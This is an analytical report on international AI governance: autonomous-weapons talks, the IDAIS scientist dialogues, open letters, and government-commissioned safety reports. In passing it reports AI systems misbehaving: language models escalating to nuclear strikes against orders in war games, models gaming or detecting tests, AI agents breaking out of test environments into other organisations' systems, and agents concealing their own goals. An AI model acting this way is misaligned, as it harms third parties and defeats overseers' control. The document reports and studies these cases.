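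| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", chiefly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The expert group, whose 2023 mandate was to draft elements of an instrument, will draft the instrument itself in 2027 and 2028. The members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, and any member can still stop it. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant step after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross regretted the result. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*States agree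 to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

The main positions differ on whether to have a treaty and on what it would cover.

| | Binding rules | Definitions and human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms and says existing law is adequate | Would keep the word "lethal"; regards human control and judgment as good practice, not a legal duty |
| Russia | Says existing law is adequate; refused a mandate to "negotiate" | Would keep "lethal" |
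| China | Abstained on the 2025 Assembly resolution | Would keep "lethal" |
| India | Among the opponents in 2021 | Would cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets; has doubts about the draft's wording on human control |
| States that want a treaty | Want a protocol, some of them within a year | Mostly want a broader definition, without "lethal" |

China's position is the least clear. In 2018 it told the expert group that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. It defined these weapons so narrowly, as ones that nobody could stop after launch, that the ban would have affected few systems an army would want. Farge names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules in November 2026, and does not mention China. But Pandey (2026) reports in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* that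 in February China had joined the United States in declining to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI, which 35 of the 85 states at a summit in Spain endorsed. The understandings that China and the United States have reached on human control are separate from the Geneva talks.

### Why the letters have not led to a treaty

After more than a decade, the states in Geneva still have no agreed definition of the weapons. Suppose an operator loads pictures of a type of tank into a drone and sends it over a valley, where it attacks the first match it finds. The drone selects and engages a target, but it is debatable whether it also identifies the target or only recognises something the operator identified in advance. Under the definition that India, Japan and Singapore prefer, the answer could decide whether the rules apply. These states say that a looser definition would also cover ordinary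 guided missiles. If the tank is empty, the word "lethal" might exclude the drone too, although the group has considered extra text to close that gap. Better drafting alone will not settle these technical arguments because, as Bruun and colleagues conclude, they reflect states' interests in how much a future instrument would cover.

Under the consensus rule, any such disagreement can block an agreement. Jurist reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but those states could not outvote Russia. The rule did not prevent a 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which the 2015 letter cited as a precedent, but no major army was relying on those weapons.

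States could negotiate outside the convention, without the objectors, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty might stigmatise the weapons even among states that refuse to join. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier treaties, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia began to withdraw from the one on mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would mostly bind the states its supporters worry about least. The consensus rule allowed the military powers to block a mandate in Geneva, but a majority vote could not have made them sign, so the rule is a poor explanation on its own for the lack of a treaty.

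Governments have grown more reluctant to limit autonomous weapons as the weapons have become more useful. The war in Ukraine has shown why an army would want them. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish the attack on its own is more useful. Autonomy also lets fewer operators control more drones. How widely armies already use such weapons is disputed. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them as already a reality and spreading fast, while activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said that drones able to strike independently have appeared in selected instances but are not in wide use. China has worked on an aircraft that can carry a hundred autonomous drones, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*.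 Nixon's generals had little use for germ weapons when he gave them up, but scientists can't tell today's generals that drones are of little use.

The signatories were also badly placed to persuade military officers. Most worked in universities or civilian companies, so their governments could treat the letters as outside opinion. By contrast, Meselson had written papers for Kissinger, and the Soviet scientists who discussed missile defence had colleagues near the leadership. The 2015 and 2017 letters went to the press and to a UN conference, where delegates followed instructions from their capitals. Some of the signatories' industry has since moved towards military work. Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025, in a blog post that Hassabis co-wrote.

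### What the letters did achieve

Supporters can answer that the letters were meant to put the subject on governments' agenda and keep it there, and that they worked. Governments set up the formal expert group within eighteen months of the 2015 letter. Ten days after the founders' letter, the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots drew diplomats' attention to it in a speech at a meeting organised by Germany (Human Rights Watch, 2017). In 2016, 19 states wanted a ban, and a large majority of states now accepts some kind of new rules.

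The dates weaken part of this claim, because governments' agreement to discuss the weapons came twenty months before the 2015 letter. Campaigners, the Red Cross and a UN human rights investigator were already pressing governments. The 2017 speech shows that the letter reached diplomats, but not that any government changed its position because of it. Recent wars may explain the later growth in support better than the letter does.

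The letters probably still had some effect. They made it difficult to dismiss the weapons as science fiction, since people building the technology said it would be feasible within years, and they gave campaigners technical authority that few of them had. Without the letters, the talks would very likely have taken place anyway, perhaps with less press attention and a slower move to a formal group. The talks have not yet produced binding rules.

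### Verification and the case for technical work

None of the three texts explained how one state could check that another was obeying a ban. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, June 2026) treats this as a task for AI researchers. It gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. Inspectors could not tell the two missiles apart from outside, so experts built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Two hostile governments could accept a physical measurement like that. AI has no equivalent, and researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet offer evidence about a system's behaviour that all experts would accept.

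Compliance is even harder to verify for autonomous weapons. The same drone can fly with or without a human choosing each target, and the difference may be a few lines of software that its owner can change after the inspectors leave. Inspectors could check how the weapon is used instead of how it is designed. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that each weapon keep a sealed record of every attack, including the operator's decision. The state would give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the record, and if they later questioned an attack, the state would have to produce a record that matched the fingerprint. This would expose later tampering, but it could not show whether the operator had thought about the target before approving the attack.

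Fujimoto and Benz also point to experiments on the AI models that armies may soon use to plan operations. In one, researchers had five language models play the leaders of rival nations. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear options, sometimes with little warning. A later study of twelve newer models found similar behaviour, including launching nuclear strikes against orders. These simulations reveal little about how an army would use a model, but diplomats cannot produce this kind of evidence themselves.

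Fujimoto and Benz accept that governments may not be ready for arms control on AI, because many are still working out what they want from it. In the meantime, they see a use for confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military AI research, which reduce suspicion without limiting anyone's weapons. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, so they are closer to the defence establishment than most signatories of the 2015 open letter, though they write in their own names.

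The seismologists' monitoring plan for the 1996 test ban supports the emphasis on technical work, though governments had commissioned the plan and wanted a ban by the time they used it. A method for checking autonomous weapons would remove one objection to a treaty, but it would not persuade governments that expect to win wars with these weapons.

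## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and the mass open letters

In July 2023 Project Syndicate's *AI's Pugwash Moment* called for scientists, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on how to govern AI, following the example of the 22 scientists who met in Nova Scotia in 1957. That October four computer scientists held a meeting of this kind at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell had presented the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

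The group has met four more times as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and published a joint statement after every meeting. Over the same period, other organisers have collected far more signatures on open letters about advanced AI.

### Who pays, and how a statement gets written

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the dialogues. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), it began as a project of FAR.AI, an American research organisation, and had become independent by May 2025. Its director, Fynn Heide, co-wrote the guide for organisers by Guest and colleagues.

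Open Philanthropy, which had also funded the project behind Rubinson's review of Pugwash, recommended two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists further grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Because these donors are all American, officials in Beijing could see the dialogues as an American project. Chinese institutes have helped to offset this by co-hosting two of the five meetings.

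Each meeting lasts two to four days. In Beijing, the participants discussed research and possible regulation on the first day and had agreed on a text by the end of it. On the second day they presented the text to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.ai, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Venice, the scientists also agreed on their statement before former heads of state and other policy experts joined them. The London participants drafted and signed theirs within three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

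Participants in the dialogues negotiate their statements, unlike the signatories of a mass letter. But people who agree on several pages in a day or two have probably started from someone's draft, and they have little time to change each other's minds. By contrast, Paul Doty's group of American and Soviet scientists kept returning to missile defence for years. The dialogues have also always produced a public text, whereas early Pugwash members mostly preferred private meetings to public resolutions.

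The founders nevertheless present themselves as heirs to Pugwash. In their Beijing statement, they credit "international scientific and governmental coordination" with helping to avert a nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, traces the dialogues back to the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and credits Pugwash with the same treaties as British Pugwash does, which is more than the evidence supports. He edits the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. The Venice signatories made a more careful claim, that verification methods trusted by all sides had allowed rival states to commit to agreements. That claim has much better support, from the seismologists' work on the test bans.

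### Oxford, Beijing and Venice

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the Oxford statement. Its 19 signers released it on 31 October 2023, just before governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. They thought AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades, and their main request was "mandatory registration" of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They proposed red lines, without saying where these should be, and any developer whose system crossed one would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy.

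In March 2024 the Beijing signatories drew five lines, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out. Under them, no AI system should:

- be able to make copies or better versions of itself "without explicit human approval and assistance";
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
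- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

To enforce the lines, the signatories also proposed that governments register large models and training runs, and that developers be required to show that their systems stayed within the limits. A country would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade with non-members, but it covered a few chemicals that could be measured in the air.

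The red lines would be hard to measure, because a regulator would have to interpret words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". Three of the lines also forbid an ability, whether or not anyone uses it. A model that can break into computers unaided would cross a red line even if only the people repairing those computers could use it.

By September 2024, when the group met in Venice, its attention had moved to the institutions that would have to enforce such limits. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who signed the statement, imagined someone detecting a model that had begun to improve itself and asked, "who are you going to call?" Portside's *Sunday Science* quotes her in its reprint of the New York Times report on the meeting. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) gives the signatories' three proposals in full.

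The first was emergency preparedness. Each country would set up an AI safety authority, and the authorities would agree on registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response) and planning for emergencies.

The second was a safety assurance framework that would require developers to submit a "high-confidence safety case" before releasing any model that exceeded a set threshold. A safety case is a structured argument that a design is safe, like those engineers prepare in other dangerous industries. The signatories reasoned that testing can reveal a danger but cannot prove that there is none. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. A government could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training.

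The remaining proposal was for research on verification, so that a government could check a developer's claims and eventually another government's. The signatories suggested audits, software that records how a model was trained, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted independent funds to pay for this work. The funds would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development in IDAIS's published text, but to a third in the text that Gardels printed.

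Futurism found the Venice statement strong on remedies but relatively vague about the dangers and how they might arise. That is a fair criticism of the text, which mentions loss of control and malicious use without explaining either. The signatories could answer that they had listed specific dangers in Beijing six months earlier.

### Shanghai and London

The next meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. In 2024 the scientists had treated deception as something to prevent, but now they wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples. According to IDAIS, they mainly asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also wanted developers to design systems to be safe from the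 start.

Afterwards they met senior Chinese officials again. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who has signed the statements since Beijing, discussed AI safety with Chinese officials in private. It also reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned at a large AI conference in the city that self-improving AI could escape control. Zheng is not among the signatories. Chinese leaders had other scientists to warn them about loss of control, so their worry about it is poor evidence of the dialogues' influence.

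In April 2026 the group met at the Royal Society in London and chose a different subject. Its statement is mainly about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who might use AI to attack computer networks or make dangerous germs. The signatories wrote that, on current trends, people with very few resources would gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in English and Chinese.

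Misuse was not a new concern, since the Oxford signatories had already mentioned terrorists and two of the Beijing red lines covered weapons and cyberattacks, but the London signatories proposed a different remedy. They said that some frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, which comes close to the ability that the Beijing signatories had wanted to forbid. They asked developers to give vetted defenders early access so they could repair the flaws first, and to check the identity of other users, but did not ask anyone to shut these systems down. They also proposed that governments and developers agree on levels of capability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and that laboratories that make DNA to order be required to screen their customers' orders.

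Loss of control over AI, the main worry in Shanghai, appears in London only as a later danger for which the cyber threat is a warning. This makes diplomatic sense. Washington and Beijing disagree about how fast to build AI and who should lead, but neither wants a criminal gang to be able to shut down its hospitals or electricity grid, and neither would have to give up any capability of its own. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar shared interest in the 1960s, when they agreed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep nuclear weapons from spreading while keeping their own. But an agreement on the London terms would leave both governments free to use AI for attacks and to build the self-improving systems that the Beijing signatories wanted to prohibit.

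The London statement calls for those release thresholds to be "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". No earlier statement in the series had stated a preference for binding rules so plainly. But the sentence is about governments and developers, and a compact between a government and the companies it regulates would not be a treaty. The signatories may have meant national laws, an agreement between states or both. The ambiguity probably made the statement easier to sign, but officials would have to resolve it before acting on the request.

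The English and Chinese versions also differ. In English, non-state actors include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. In Chinese, they are people acting without a government's authorisation. Governments do hire private hacking companies for intelligence work, and such a company could fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. This difference would matter a great deal in a legal text. Near the end, the stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese, a difference that looks like careless translation.

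### The signatories and their governments

According to IDAIS's lists, people working in mainland China made up four of the 19 signatories in Oxford, 13 of 24 in Beijing, 11 of 31 in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. Many of them have close ties to the state. Fu Ying, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, is a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. Concordia AI reports that she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Xue Lan directs Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI. Two of the Shanghai signatories work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

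Others lead laboratories that depend on public money. Several of the Chinese institutions involved receive state funds and advise the government, according to Portside's copy of the New York Times report. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how leading Chinese experts set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

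Western signatories also have connections, but mostly to other kinds of institution. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was a justice of the California Supreme Court. A serving official of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice, so that meeting came closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II. The lists from 2023 to 2025 show no signatory with a post in the United States government.

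Pugwash had much the same imbalance between its Soviet and American members. The Chinese signatories may have used their official ties to bring the scientists' arguments to the leadership, as Soviet members probably did with missile defence. Or signatories with official careers may have agreed only to what Beijing already accepted. In that case, Western readers can learn something useful about Chinese policy from the statements, but the statements did not change it.

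The available evidence doesn't show which of these has happened. By the organisers' own account, Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines in Beijing, but that did not commit them to anything. After the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference when making policy, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). He is well placed to know, but he is also one of the founders, and he did not name a policy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements, so they have at least reached international officials.

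### The mass letters

The open letters on advanced AI have attracted more signatures and more publicity than the dialogues.

| Date | Signatories | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | More than 1,000 researchers and technologists at first | A six-month pause in AI development |
| May 2023 | More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
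| September 2025 | About 200 experts and more than 70 organisations | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 |
| October 2025 | More than 100,000 people, most of them not scientists | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| July 2026 | 1,386 employees of AI companies | American support for international tools to control the pace of AI progress |
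| October 2026 | 420 scientists | Isolation of models capable of cyberattacks, and an international body to set standards |

Company leaders treated the first two letters very differently. The pause letter appeared just after OpenAI released GPT-4, and leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected its request, PBS reported. Two months later, top executives from three of the leading companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The statement did not ask the companies to do anything in particular, which probably explains much of the difference.

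A few Chinese scientists signed some of these texts, and they were often the same ones who attended the dialogues. Ya-Qin Zhang signed the extinction statement, as did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhang and Yao signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The Future of Life Institute organised that call, as it had the 2015 letter on weapons. Fewer Chinese company leaders have taken part. IAPS, an American AI policy think tank, knew of fewer warnings of catastrophe from them than from American executives, though it pointed to the corporate signatories in Beijing. These included the head of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

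The signatories of the September 2025 call, who included former presidents and ministers from several countries, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* objected that the signatories had suggested possible steps without demanding any. With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

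The two letters of 2026 are more specific. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing down, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They didn't ask for a pause. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed, as did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The first twenty signatories listed all work for American organisations, and the request is not addressed to Beijing.

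The October letter followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke out of weak test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) asks developers to start by disconnecting such models from the internet. An international body would then work out how to give them more freedom safely, and companies would have to report their failures to it. The signatories came from 34 countries and included Hinton and Bengio, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not sign and considers the incidents mainly engineering failures. The signatories had tried to accommodate that view by acknowledging that one could blame either the models' behaviour or careless security, and by recommending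 work on both.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that these texts are vague, which is much truer of some than others. The extinction statement was one sentence long, whereas the London signatories specified which data developers should leave out when training models that anyone can download. The October 2026 letter contains a measure that a laboratory could adopt the same day. A vague text can show that people who disagree about remedies share a worry, but it gives diplomats little to negotiate over.

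Another objection is that the same few people keep signing. Bengio has signed the pause letter, the extinction statement, all five dialogue statements and the October 2026 letter. Six people appear on all four dialogue lists from 2023 to 2025, and two of them, Heide and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, lead the organisations that ran the meetings. A government can reasonably treat ten statements from overlapping groups as a few opinions repeated. In the dialogues, the repetition is partly intended, because people who keep meeting can judge each other's sincerity, as the members of Doty's group did. The objection is stronger against the mass letters, whose weight depends on how many independent people sign them.

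Commercial interest is harder to dismiss. Gardels contrasts "disinterested scientists" with the companies that deploy AI, but the two groups overlap. Besides the Chinese company leaders, a researcher at Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Dawn Song, who signed in Oxford and Beijing as a Berkeley professor, was a vice-president at Meta when she signed the employees' statement. Critics suspect executives issue warnings to make their products sound powerful, or to encourage rules that smaller rivals could not afford. The employees can answer that a slower pace would cost their employers money, and that the people building a technology know most about it. But they gave up nothing at the time they made their request. The biologists who called for the pause of 1974 gave up experiments of their own, which persuaded others in a way that signing alone could not. The AI signatories say competition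 makes such a step impossible for any one company, but that excuses a chief executive answerable to investors more than it excuses an individual scientist.

Some critics worry that the meetings could help a rival build better AI. The Venice signatories proposed to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from the competition over capabilities, but some knowledge is useful for both. Testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon, for example, requires knowing what help would be useful. There is precedent for this concern, since three of the Soviet scientists at Asilomar reportedly concealed their links to a secret germ weapons programme. Organisers can reduce the risk by choosing subjects such as warning signs, incident reports and audits, which reveal less than training methods do. In Venice the scientists wanted governments to have a way to discuss risks without companies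 handing over their secrets. In London they asked that research on biological defence avoid advancing the means of attack.

The dialogues are probably weakest in Washington. The scientists presented their work to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and again in Shanghai, but the organisers describe no comparable meeting with American officials. The US government has dealt mainly with companies. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures that has no formal means of enforcement, according to Reuters. Many of the employees who signed the July statement work for these companies, so they may have a better chance than the professors of being heard in Washington. But these employees also have the most obvious commercial interest of any signatories, and hardly any of them have taken part in the dialogues with Chinese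 scientists.

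## AI reports commissioned by governments

Since 2023 governments have commissioned reports on AI from scientists. Scientists who join a dialogue or sign an open letter, by contrast, choose their own subject and then have to find officials who will listen. Often the same people do both. Bengio chairs one of the commissioned projects, co-chairs another and sits on the steering committee of a third. Russell, Yao and Zhang, who founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with him, advise on two of them.

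### The International AI Safety Report

Governments launched the *International AI Safety Report* project at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, and more than 100 experts contributed to it.

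Governments take part through an advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues say that 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member for the second edition. The members commented on a draft, but the writers decided what to change. The report does not commit any government to its findings and makes no specific policy recommendations.

The Chinese government supported the second edition and nominated an adviser to it. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers, and one of the writers works for Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second. Americans still did much of the writing, and the companies that reviewed a draft included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but no Chinese company.

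The report found more evidence of severe risks than there had been a year earlier, but most of it was indirect. Several companies had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, though this did not show that the models would do so. Companies' security teams had also reported more criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks. Testing had become less reliable because models more often recognised that they were in a test or exploited loopholes in it, and a model that recognised a test could pass it without being safe.

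Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. They do not choose between the two because they have a rule against recommending policy. They narrowed the second edition to risks from the most capable systems, dropping subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel.

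### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has sponsored a narrower project, a list of priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 experts from 11 countries produced the first edition after a conference in April 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials of the country's media and technology regulator. A second meeting, in May 2026, had participants from 13 countries and led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

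The contributors in 2026 included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. They also included officials from Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, among others, and two researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Everyone contributed as an individual, and the list includes nobody from an American government agency.

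The lead writers drafted a text based on the International AI Safety Report and other surveys of research needs, then revised it over several rounds of comments from the participants. The participants had more time to object than the signatories of the dialogue statements did, but research priorities are easier to agree on than prohibitions.

The first edition grouped research under three headings: assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling systems already in use. The second edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, which covers work such as repairing software faster and screening orders for custom-made DNA. Casper and Mindermann explain that a growing number of incidents had shown prevention alone was not enough. They also give more attention to models that behave differently when they detect a test, and to models that anyone can download, which they estimate are three to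 twelve months behind the best closed ones. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

The contributors argue that much of this research is of "mutual interest", meaning that a company or country could share it with a competitor without giving up much. They compare it to Boeing and Airbus sharing aviation safety information. Their examples include standards for managing risk, methods for evaluating it, agreed thresholds for unacceptable danger, and some verification techniques. Mechanisms built into AI chips that let a company, or even a state, prove that it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets would be the most relevant to a treaty.

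The comparison with aviation is weaker for some of the other research on the list. Boeing gains nothing when an Airbus crashes, but a government with its own hackers may gain from a rival's weak defences. The contributors want harder tests of a model's hacking skill, which a government could also use to measure how good its own tools were. They exclude sensitive intellectual property from what rivals might share, and governments would presumably exclude much more.

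The Singapore text also lists "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control among the things researchers still need to define. Two years earlier, several members of the steering committee had signed the Beijing statement, which called for governments to enforce red lines. The Singapore text is less ambitious, but it addresses the main weakness of the Beijing red lines, their vague wording.

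### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an intergovernmental meeting to which the panel reports. The United States let the resolution pass, although that same morning it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

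On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The secretary-general had chosen them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that China, Russia and America's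 allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

The panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Two of them are from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* in July 2026. The report covers far more than the International AI Safety Report, including jobs, children's safety and the many languages that AI serves badly. The panel warned that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It was cautious about biological weapons, listing the actual extent of the risk from private groups as "poorly understood". The Singapore contributors, publishing in the same month, wrote that a major AI-assisted biological attack might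 be possible within months or years. The two statements are compatible, but officials who read only one would be much more or less alarmed than those who read only the other.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and all 193 UN member states could take part. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for poorer countries to develop and use AI) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. Many of the governments that support the panel therefore want something other than limits on frontier AI, and most of them have no frontier AI of their own. The panel estimates that the United States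 and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

In September the UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first short brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that all three conditions for losing control were present in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

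### Who has the last word

The founders of these three projects had the IPCC as an example, but none of the projects followed its central rule that government delegates approve a report's summary line by line.

| | What governments do | Who settles the wording | Time between reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Nominate authors and review drafts | Authors, then government delegates for the summary | Six to seven years |
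| International AI Safety Report | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Bengio and the writers | About a year |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore organises the meeting; some others send officials | Lead writers, after comments from participants | About a year |
| UN panel | Appointed the members by vote | The members, by "broad consensus" | A year, with briefs in between |

The speed of AI progress is a good reason to publish AI reports every year, rather than every six years as in an IPCC cycle. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three to eight times between annual reports. Over a six-year cycle it would grow more than a thousand times, and by the end the report would describe systems no longer in use.

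Governments also negotiated over the UN panel's independence. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel, while richer countries opposed giving governments any channel of influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules. In the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member states sets the rules.

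A week after the report's release, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not explained how it settles disagreements. Its members affirm broad agreement but need not endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which points were disputed. The panel has named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings, and the panel's press office has since stated that the UN does not review or approve them. The complaints about disagreements and funding still look fair. The IPCC handles disagreements better, by describing them in standard terms.

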